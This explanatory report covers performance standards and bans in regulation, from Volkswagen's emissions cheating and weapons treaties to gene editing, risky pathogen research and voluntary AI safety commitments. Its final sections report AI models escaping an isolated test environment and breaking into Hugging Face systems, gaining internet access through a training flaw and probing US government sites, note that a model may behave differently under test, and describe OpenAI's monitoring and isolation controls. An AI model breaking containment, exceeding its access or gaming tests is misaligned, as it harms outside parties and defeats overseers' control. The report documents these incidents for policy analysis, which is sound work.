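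New Zealand is still changing who pays for defects. A bill that passed its first reading on 2 July 2026 would make each party liable only for its own share. The current rule has made councils overcautious, which delays building, according to New Zealand Legislation's *Building Amendment Bill*. But under the new rule, a homeowner could lose the share owed by a bankrupt builder. The bill would therefore require warranties for most new homes and for major renovations worth $100,000 or more, and insurance for designers and engineers, according to the New Zealand Government's *Landmark bill to improve the building system and boost growth* (2026). A parliamentary committee is due to report on the bill by 29 December 2026.

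### Cleaner cars since 1970

Performance standards worked much better for car exhaust. In 1970 the US Congress ordered a 90% cut in carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons from new cars by 1975, and a similar cut in nitrogen oxides by 1976. Car makers protested that they lacked the technology, and the government postponed the deadlines several times. But from 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters, which turn much of the pollution into less harmful gases. Honda met the early limits with a redesigned engine and no converter, which a rule requiring converters would not have allowed.

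Lead in petrol ruins catalytic converters, so the EPA supplemented the limits by requiring large petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel.

The EPA estimates that new cars emit about 99% less of the most common pollutants than 1970 models. Total carbon monoxide emissions from American road vehicles fell by roughly 90% between 1970 and 2020, even though people drove more than twice as far. Most of this improvement probably came from the limits, because drivers gain little from cleaning their own exhaust and few would have paid extra for it.

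Exhaust emissions suit a performance standard well because a laboratory can measure the harmful gases directly, repeat the test and get the result before a vehicle model goes on sale.

### How Volkswagen passed the test

In the standard American test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published schedule of speeds. This makes results comparable but also makes the test easy to recognise. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that had to emit no more than 0.07 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. These gases damage the lungs and help to form smog. Removing them from diesel exhaust can burn extra fuel, wear out parts or use up a fluid that the owner has to refill.

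Volkswagen programmed its engine computers to recognise test conditions and turn on the full pollution controls only during tests. US law prohibits such software as a "defeat device". In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. That maximum is 2.8 grams per mile, not far below the emissions of a typical 1960s car with no pollution controls.

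Researchers, rather than regulators, discovered this. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, paid a team at West Virginia University to measure diesel cars' emissions on the road with portable equipment. In 2014 they reported that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times. A BMW mostly stayed within the limit, so it was achievable on the road. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and updated the software, but California's regulators kept testing and found that emissions were still too high. Volkswagen admitted the deception to the regulators in September 2015, as the California Air Resources Board's *Federal court approves $14.7 billion settlement in VW cheating case* recounts.

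Volkswagen had sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, and about 11 million worldwide had similar software. The $14.7 billion settlement of 2016 covered the American cars with 2.0-litre engines, and most of the money went to buybacks and compensation. The following year the company agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay another $4.3 billion, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. Steven Barrett of MIT and colleagues estimated in 2015 that excess pollution from the American cars would cause about 59 early deaths in the United States.

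The EPA had seen this kind of evasion before. In 1998 it sued the leading makers of heavy truck engines, whose computers kept emissions low at the speeds and loads used in the test but let them rise during long motorway drives. The makers disputed that this was a defeat device but settled for $83 million. Coglianese and Nash write in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation* that the engines released more than a million excess tons of nitrogen oxides and may have contributed to over 4,100 early deaths. As part of the settlement, West Virginia University developed portable testing equipment. The EPA then required road tests for trucks but still checked cars mainly in the laboratory, so Volkswagen's method could still work.

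After the scandal, the EPA told car makers that it might test any model under ordinary driving conditions, but did not reveal exactly how. The European Union, which had been preparing a road test before the scandal, applied it to new models from September 2017 and to all new cars from September 2019. Regulators at first allowed cars to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, and later lowered this to about 1.5 times. Roadside measurements have since found that diesels approved under the new test emit far less nitrogen oxide than those approved just before it.

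### What a test has to do

Coglianese (2017), in *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, warns that performance standards can work poorly when regulators cannot adequately define, measure or monitor performance. A test has to track the harm, be hard to game and give its result before the harm occurs.

Early American air bags passed a test that did not track the harm closely enough. Regulators used crash dummies the size of an average man, so manufacturers built air bags that opened with enough force to protect one. Some of these air bags killed children and small adults in minor collisions. The manufacturers had not cheated, and regulators solved the problem by adding dummies of other sizes. In *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, published in The Regulatory Review, Coglianese describes a similar fault with child-resistant medicine bottles. Many adults also found the bottles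 hard to open, so they left the caps off, and regulators eventually had to test the bottles on adults as well.

Gaming is harder to fix because firms adapt to each new test and can do so without breaking the law. In 2014, before the Volkswagen scandal, the International Council on Clean Transportation found that, on the road, 15 new diesel cars emitted on average about seven times the European limit. Some makers reduced pollution controls in cold weather and argued that the law allowed this to protect the engine. Regulators can make gaming harder by varying the test, keeping parts of it secret and checking products after sale, but these measures also make results less predictable for honest firms. An AI model that behaves differently when it detects a test raises the same problem, even if nobody programmed it to.

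New Zealand's inspectors had to approve a house when it was new, but a leaking wall could take years to rot. By the time the first failures appeared, builders had put the same walls on thousands of other homes. The damage was expensive but repairable, so the country could still learn from it and change the rules.

For rare catastrophes, regulators can't safely learn this way, and they would need an enormous amount of experience to measure performance directly. Suppose a regulator wants to be 95% confident that a type of nuclear reactor has a chance of meltdown of no more than *p* a year. If the chance were exactly *p*, the probability of *n* reactor-years without a meltdown would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The regulator needs this to be 5% or less:

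(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives *n* ≈ 3/*p*

If *p* is one in 10,000, the regulator needs about 30,000 reactor-years without a meltdown. The world's roughly 440 reactors would take almost 70 years to accumulate that many, even if they were all the same type.

The models that regulators use instead cannot cover every way an accident might happen. A participant at the 2002 workshop described by Coglianese and colleagues warned of "legitimate self-delusion", in which a firm interprets its model so that its own plans look safe. The firm may sincerely believe the result, so penalties for fraud would not help much. Independent experts can check the model, but few people may understand it well enough.

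Regulators can also monitor smaller problems that tend to come before an accident. Frequent unplanned shutdowns at a nuclear plant, for example, may point to poor maintenance even if none is dangerous. One agency at the workshop rated firms on such indicators and asked for corrections after two consecutive "risky" ratings. This lets a regulator act early, but it must know how accidents usually begin, and regulators of a new technology may not.

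## Bans in biology, from the 1972 weapons convention to mirror life

Nobody can undo an epidemic, so governments have often responded to the worst dangers in biology with bans. They have outlawed biological weapons, and many have outlawed creating gene-edited babies. The US government has stopped paying for some research that makes pathogens more dangerous. Some scientists now want to forbid mirror bacteria, which nobody has yet made. These bans are hard to write mainly because medicine and ordinary research need much the same microbes, equipment and skills as the forbidden work.

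### Biological weapons

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969. Two years later the UN General Assembly adopted the Biological Weapons Convention by 110 votes to none, as Tuzmukhamedov recounts in *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling*. The treaty took effect in March 1975 and has 187 members, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' page *About the Biological Weapons Convention*.

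The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has a general-purpose criterion, which covers every item held for a forbidden purpose. Members may not make or keep microbes or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. A vaccine company can therefore keep a few vials of anthrax, but a government cannot stockpile tonnes of the same strain. A list of banned microbes would not have worked well, because vaccine researchers need anthrax bacteria and a list written in 1972 would have left out every organism engineered later. The treaty also bans weapons and equipment designed to spread such agents. It does not explicitly forbid their use, but NTI, a non-profit security group, notes that members agreed in 1996 that use is also a violation.

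The criterion covers genetically engineered germs, even though the treaty is older than genetic engineering. But it makes a breach depend on purpose, which is hard for outsiders to judge. In the late 1990s the CIA built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet for spreading anthrax, without putting anthrax in it. American officials called this defensive research, but some arms control experts thought it broke the treaty.

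The treaty has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto. Only Russia has done so, in 2022, with an unfounded claim about laboratories in Ukraine.

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three sponsors, but its secret weapons programme grew after it signed. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian drug organisation and developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and other countries had no right to inspect the site. They learned the scale of the programme only after a senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted the violation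 in 1992.

Iraq, which had signed the treaty but not yet ratified it, filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin before the Gulf War of 1991. UN inspectors uncovered the programme after the war, partly because Iraq had imported far more growth medium for bacteria than its hospitals could use. Inspection can therefore work in biology, but these inspectors had powers that Iraq had to accept because it had lost the war.

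The treaty's members negotiated a permanent inspection system from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. The argument had some merit, because a government can destroy a bacterial culture within hours and regrow it later from a single vial, and a fermenter that makes vaccine can also make a weapon.

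No government now admits to having biological weapons. This is probably partly due to the 1972 convention, though armies also have practical reasons to avoid a weapon that acts slowly and can infect their own troops. The convention did little to stop a government determined to cheat.

### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, uses the same criterion. Any toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and amount fit that purpose. But this treaty adds three lists of chemicals. The first contains substances with almost no peaceful use, such as sarin and mustard gas, and a country may hold at most one tonne of these in total. The other two contain chemicals that industry uses. Countries must declare plants that handle more than set amounts of them, and inspectors can visit.

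Inspectors use the lists to decide where to look, but the ban also covers chemicals that are not listed. Chlorine is on none of the lists, because water companies worldwide use it, but dropping it on a town is still a violation.

Members also had to declare their existing weapons and destroy them under supervision. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which employs the inspectors, has verified the destruction of 72,304 tonnes. Eight countries had declared these stocks, according to India's National Authority Chemical Weapons Convention. In September 2017, the OPCW announced that Russia, which had more than half, had destroyed the last of its 39,967 tonnes (OPCW, 2017). The United States finished in July 2023, eleven years after its final deadline.

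The known violations involved weapons outside the declared stocks. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. Other countries helped to remove and destroy all of this declared stock, as The New Arab's *Syria's chemical weapon stash '100 percent destroyed'* reported. But Syria had not declared all its weapons. International investigators concluded that Syrian forces used sarin again in Khan Shaykhun in 2017, killing more than 80 people, and chlorine in Douma in 2018, killing 43.

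In March 2018, less than six months after Russia destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons, someone poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in England with a Novichok nerve agent. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, but Russia denies involvement. The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals did not then include Novichoks, though its general-purpose criterion already covered them. Members added them the following year.

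The Chemical Weapons Convention has achieved more than the biological one, and its results can be measured in tonnes of weapons destroyed. This is partly because a militarily useful stock of nerve gas weighs many tonnes and needs bunkers and special plants, whereas a stock of bacteria can be grown from a small sample. Even so, inspectors mostly check what a country declares. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, but no member has ever done so.

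### Gene-edited babies

Doctors can treat some diseases by editing genes in a patient's blood cells, and the patient's children don't inherit the changes, but edits to an embryo, egg or sperm can pass to all later generations. In 1997 the Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention prohibited any intervention that aims to change the genes of a person's descendants. About 30 European countries have ratified it. Britain and Germany have not, though both forbid heritable editing under their own laws.

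In 2020 the bioethicist Françoise Baylis and colleagues surveyed the rules in 106 countries. They found relevant policies in 96 countries, 75 of which prohibited starting a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo. Five of the 75 allowed exceptions, and no country expressly permitted the practice. But the survey counted guidelines as well as laws, and a guideline may carry no penalty.

China had only a guideline from 2003, in which its health ministry told fertility clinics not to alter the genes of embryos for reproduction. In November 2018 the biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV, as Foong (2025) recounts in *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*. He had used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of HIV need to enter cells. The twins' father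 had HIV, but clinics could already safely prevent a father from infecting his child. The edits also did not match the natural mutation that protects some people, so nobody knows whether the girls are resistant.

A journalist at MIT Technology Review, not an inspector, discovered the experiment. The journalist found the trial in a Chinese registry and published the story just before a conference in Hong Kong where He Jiankui was due to speak. He Jiankui had forged an ethics approval, and several American scientists who knew or suspected what he was planning raised no public alarm. He wanted recognition and had prepared videos about the twins, but a clinic that wanted to keep such a birth secret could probably do so for years.

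A third edited child was born in 2019. That December a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine without a licence. China then had no law that made the editing itself a crime. A year later it made implanting a gene-edited or cloned human embryo a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison. He has since left prison and resumed gene-editing research, without government support, according to Foong's *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2025).

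No further births have become public, which suggests that the bans and the outcry discouraged imitators. But the pressure to lift the bans is growing. Preventive, a company in San Francisco, said in 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to find out whether embryo editing can be safe. Manhattan Genomics, in New York, also hopes to edit embryos to prevent inherited disease. Since 2015 Congress has barred the FDA from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo, but it must renew the ban every year. The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive had looked at working in the United Arab Emirates.

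In May 2025 three organisations that represent gene and cell therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on editing the human germline (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). They cited weak evidence of safety, the small number of cases in which editing would help, and the lack of ethical agreement. BioNews' *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline* points out that the statement has no legal force.

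The argument that embryo editing is unnecessary is strong for now, because most couples who carry a genetic disease can have several embryos tested and choose a healthy one. The safety argument depends on evidence that could change. In June 2026 Chemical & Engineering News reported that a newer technique, base editing, corrected some mutations in human embryos and created others. In *Society is not ready to bet on embryo editing*, Smith and Hunt (2026) also warn of eugenics and greater inequality, risks that better techniques would not remove.

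### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

In 2011 two teams with NIH funding altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Supporters of such "gain-of-function" research say it helps scientists recognise dangerous mutations early and prepare vaccines. Critics say an escaped virus could start a pandemic, and that safer methods such as computer modelling could answer many of the same questions. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) sets out both positions.

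Since then the US government has changed its definition of the research that worries it several times:

| Year | Research covered | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Work likely to make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or more contagious | No new federal funding |
| 2017 | Work likely to create or use an enhanced pathogen that could cause a pandemic | Extra review before funding |
| 2024 | A wider range of pathogens and experiments | Extra review, due to start in May 2025 |
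| 2025 | Seven kinds of dangerous change to any infectious agent or toxin | Funding suspended |
| 2026 | The same seven changes, including work with a "substantial risk" of causing one | Funding prohibited |

The 2014 pause followed accidents in the government's own laboratories, according to NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*. In one, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of its workers to live anthrax. NIH sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects that the pause might cover. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services, its parent department, adopted a process for reviewing proposals one by one. No other department set up such a process, and reviewers examined only a handful of projects in the years that followed.

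One reason for the small number was the definition. Researchers at the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China, funded by a 2014 NIH grant, put spike proteins from eight other coronaviruses into a bat coronavirus. Spike proteins help a virus attach to cells, and the altered virus could infect human cells. Critics said both the 2014 pause and the 2017 process should have covered this work. Others answered that the original virus could already infect human cells, so the researchers had not enhanced it. The Congressional Research Service says NIH reportedly took the second view. Both sides agreed on what the researchers had done but disagreed about how much more dangerous a virus must become to count as enhanced, and what it should be compared with.

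The 2024 policy tried to settle such questions. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had long called for stricter oversight, gave it an A minus and told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) of the New York Times that it was "a lot clearer and more specific" than the old guidance. It was never tried, because on 5 May 2025, the day before it was due to take effect, President Trump ordered officials to replace it within 120 days and to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime.

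The White House order *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) lists seven outcomes that a covered project might "seek or achieve". They include making an agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct agent. Many routine experiments do one of these things. Researchers often adapt a human virus to mice to study it, and they grow drug-resistant bacteria to learn how a drug works. The order covers such work only if it "could result in significant societal consequences", so whether an experiment is covered depends almost entirely on how an official interprets that phrase.

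NIH gave institutions until 30 June 2025 to review all their projects (Elliott 2025) and suspended 40 of them. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article in Science, reports that about half involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable with antibiotics. Some of the others studied antibodies and used no pathogen. These suspensions are the best evidence that the definition was too broad.

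The replacement policy came almost eleven months late, in July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of the seven outcomes, if it could also have serious consequences for society. Scientists must certify that their proposals comply. Doubtful cases go to a new independent body, which should normally advise within 90 days. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding for life sciences for up to five years.

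The government describes this as a move from lists of pathogens to a judgement of risk. Like the general-purpose criterion in the weapons treaties, the policy has much the same advantage of covering things that no list mentions. But the chemical weapons treaty also kept its lists, so a company can look up whether it must declare a substance, while American biologists now have less to look up. In the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary of the Science article, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Lipsitch says that officials could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall told Science that researchers cannot always predict what an experiment will produce, and that this is why they do experiments.

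The independent body should help, since scientists can get an answer before starting and the agency that wants to fund the work no longer judges it alone. But scientists still have an incentive to stay well away from anything the ban might cover, because a mistake could cost their university five years of grants. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM 2026) objects that the categories are broad enough to impede the response to future outbreaks. The policy says it does not prohibit developing essential medicines and vaccines, and a footnote tells reviewers to weigh such benefits, so the reviewers have to decide how far the ban extends.

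The policy has two large gaps. It works mostly through funding, as NIH's rules on genetic engineering did in 1976, so a company that takes no federal money can ignore it. The government acknowledges that only a new law could stop privately funded work. The policy also does not prohibit purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless a foreign country or organisation on a US list of concern is involved. Otherwise, the restrictions begin when someone proposes to make the agent.

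### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Life on Earth almost always uses the same form of each. Its proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, and its DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of every such molecule.

*Alerte à la biologie miroir*, in CNRS Le journal, reports that 38 scientists warned in December 2024 against making a mirror bacterium. Immune systems recognise germs largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might go undetected in people, animals and plants and cause fatal infections. Its natural enemies might also be unable to attack it. If it escaped, it could spread through many species at once, and people might have no way to remove it. The scientists, some of whom had worked towards mirror cells, asked that no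 one create mirror life unless compelling evidence showed it to be safe.

Nobody can create mirror life yet. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025) reports scientists' estimate that creating it within ten years would take an effort comparable to the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion. Glickstein's *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (2026) estimates that it is 10 to 30 years away. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life "is growing", according to BBC Science Focus.

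The effort to ban mirror life is a rare attempt to forbid a capability before it exists, as some campaigners also propose for AI. The Biological Weapons Convention would not be enough, because it allows work with a peaceful purpose, which would include a biologist making a mirror bacterium out of curiosity. The scientists behind the effort worry mainly that the organism would exist, whatever its maker intends.

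The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that it helps to have the warning before mirror bacteria exist, since nuclear weapons already existed when experts raised the alarm about them, and that mirror bacteria appear to offer little benefit for the risk. No company sells them and no army relies on them, so a ban would take nothing from anyone today. Individual mirror molecules last longer in the body than natural ones and could make useful drugs. Chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell, so a ban on whole organisms would not stop this work. It would be harder to decide whether to restrict research that could bring a mirror cell closer but also has other uses.

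Sceptics think a ban is premature. The blog post *Mirror Life* draws on an essay by Alexander Titus, who argues that people have repeatedly called for bans in biology because of imagined disasters that never happened. The early rules on genetic engineering support his argument, but NIH could relax those rules later, whereas a mirror bacterium in the wild might be impossible to eradicate. The Congressional Research Service raises a stronger objection to any moratorium, which is that scientists could move to countries without one.

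Restrictions so far are modest. Britain's main public research funder has added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Participants at a 2025 conference marking fifty years since Asilomar signed a statement against creating mirror life unless research shows convincingly that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium.

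The firmest rule on mirror life is the American policy of July 2026. A footnote lists the creation of mirror organisms among the forbidden outcomes, so federal agencies may not fund it. In 2019 the National Science Foundation had awarded nearly $4 million to two universities to design and build mirror cells. The policy does not stop privately funded laboratories from trying to create mirror organisms, and no government had passed a law against mirror life by September 2026, according to Huxiu.

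## Voluntary AI safety commitments, 2023 to 2026

Like the genetic engineers of 1974, frontier AI companies began with voluntary promises. These led to detailed safety plans and, in 2026, to two pauses at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. But companies also weakened or withdrew some of their firmest promises, often because they feared falling behind rivals.

### What the companies promised

The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight commitments that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made on 21 July 2023. The companies agreed to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, for dangers such as biosecurity and cybersecurity risks. They also agreed to share information about risks, help outsiders report flaws, and protect their model weights, the numbers a model learns in training.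 Someone who steals the weights can run the model without its owner's safeguards. The other four commitments covered labels for AI-generated content, public reports on what models can do, research on risks to society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change.

Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The first version of the commitments applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so it excluded GPT-4 and every other model then in use. The companies said the commitments would last until regulations on the same issues came into force. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, wrote in its *NOTEWORTHY* (2023) that they were "a valuable first step" towards binding rules.

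Sixteen companies went further at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) committed each company to publishing a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework would define the thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it. If a company could not keep a model below those thresholds, it would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all".

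That last promise resembles a capability prohibition because it covers development as well as release. But each company sets its own thresholds, with advice from governments only "as appropriate", and decides whether its safeguards are good enough. Companies may also change their approach if they publish their reasons. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but added that other regulation would have to accompany it.

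Many signatories missed the deadline. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in March 2025, two of which had signed after the summit. Google had published a framework, but it released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model that March, weeks before publishing any report on the model's safety tests. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, which the company denied.

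### How an if-then rule works

Under a safety framework, if a model reaches a capability threshold, the company must have the matching safeguards in place before it continues developing the model or releases it. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI may not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must also sufficiently minimize the risk during development, even if it doesn't plan to release the model.

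An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

OpenAI's handling of cyberattack capability is the fullest example so far. In December 2025 the company began planning on the assumption that new models could pose a High risk, as Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*. On 7 August 2026 it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model still in development. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Although OpenAI had only preliminary test results, it tightened security and slowed development, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

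In September Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. With the right tools, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how the company delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. OpenAI then judged the safeguards sufficient and had launched the model by 11 September.

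The framework therefore delayed Astra by some weeks but did not stop it, which is a good result if the safeguards work. But the framework sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently minimized", and the people who decided that Astra met the requirement run the company that sells it.

### How companies scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most thorough check on the White House commitments in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, two years after the first companies signed. They graded all 16 signatories by dividing the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately answered each question for each company, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their colleagues.

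The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored 83%, Anthropic 80%, Google 77%, Microsoft 73%, and Amazon and Meta 67% each. These six were the only members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Apple, the last company to sign, scored 13%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The average for help for outsiders who report flaws was 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government or tested for every kind of danger in the commitments. All 16 described what their models can do, which also helps to sell the models. The average for labelling AI-generated content was 92%, but companies that made no images or audio got full marks by default.

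These scores measure published evidence, not safety. A company that protects its model weights well but keeps its methods secret gets a zero, even though most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. A report by OpenAI (2025) described its access controls, security tests and rewards for finding flaws, but it came out after the researchers' cut-off. In other cases the grading was generous. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting images of abuse.

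The scores don't show whether the companies' promises changed their behavior, and the White House set up no system to check. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company has kept them, and that each company report its progress, for instance after six months.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, produced a newer grading, its summer 2026 index. Seven experts graded nine companies, and Anthropic led in five of the six areas, according to Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026). AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reported that the index also found the industry as a whole fell short on "existential" threats, so a high rank means only that a company did better than its rivals.

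Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) highlighted another finding, that leading companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols. The institute is not neutral, but outsiders can check this finding by comparing old and new versions of the companies' policies.

### Promises that companies withdrew

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the best-known promise, a commitment in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do, from the third version of the policy. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones carried on, the world could become less safe. The company would still consider a delay if it led the field and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised regular reports on risk, and it separated what it would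 do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

OpenAI had already revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 so that it could lower its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. The revision also removed persuasion from the dangers the framework tracks. In February 2025, Google also mentioned competition when it dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

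The argument about competition is reasonable. If a careful company stops for a year and its rivals do not, it loses customers, researchers and influence over the industry, and a rival may build the dangerous model anyway. But companies are most likely to reach a dangerous threshold during a race, so a promise that lapses when rivals continue gives little protection when people need it most. Competition is also at least as good a reason to adopt a rule that binds every developer as it is to drop the promise.

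Other changes made frameworks more detailed. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It says it explains how the company's practices fit legal requirements in California and the EU, where such frameworks are no longer purely voluntary (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the laws' thresholds for computing power. OpenAI kept the older framework for its own approach, which does not depend on those thresholds and in places goes beyond the law.

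### Two pauses at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped an isolated environment during a security test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The main one was a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release. The harm therefore occurred during development, the stage at which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required the least. At that stage it required safeguards against a model's dangerous abilities only at the Critical level, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical.

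OpenAI immediately stopped research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, and then decided case by case which could resume. On 18 August it announced that it had also paused some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold while staff tested the safeguards on smaller runs.

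OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company had not previously monitored every run in which models used tools. Its new system examines models' internal activity as well as their actions. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they should stop the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

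On 20 September another research model gained limited access to the internet through a flaw in its training environment. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work continued for about two and a half hours. OpenAI gave these times, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news article. If staff treated the alert as serious, they took far longer than the August rule allowed. OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added two independent barriers to the internet.

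The public learned of this pause only five or six days after it began. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites during the summer, and it announced the pause hours later. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the agents did not appear to have disclosed any non-public information. Even so, with earlier disclosure, other companies could have checked their own agents for the same behaviour months sooner. OpenAI's full report on the July break-in appeared on 26 August, more than seven weeks after staff began responding to it.

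### The rules of November 2026

On 18 November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for three stages of a model's life. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

| Stage | Where the model works | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated systems with no internet connection | Isolation; monitoring of all activity; a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order |
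| Internal use | Ordinary staff work, with access to the internet, company messages and source code | Tests of how the model behaves and how easily people can monitor it; filters against cyber and biological misuse; monitoring of all activity |
| Public release | Customers' own tasks | Further tests, including some by outsiders for the most capable models; filters; investigation of suspicious accounts |

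OpenAI relies mainly on isolation in the research stage because it does not think it can yet trust a model's training to prevent harm. It uses its strongest models to continually attack the barriers, so that staff find weaknesses before a model in training does. OpenAI can measure whether it meets the 35-second limit, as with a performance standard, but the limit covers only how fast a model stops after someone gives the order, and in September most of the delay came before the order.

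According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI investigates every failure of a safeguard, whether or not it caused harm, and discloses it where possible and appropriate, with the company deciding what is appropriate. Any employee can now propose that OpenAI publish an incident, and if people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides.

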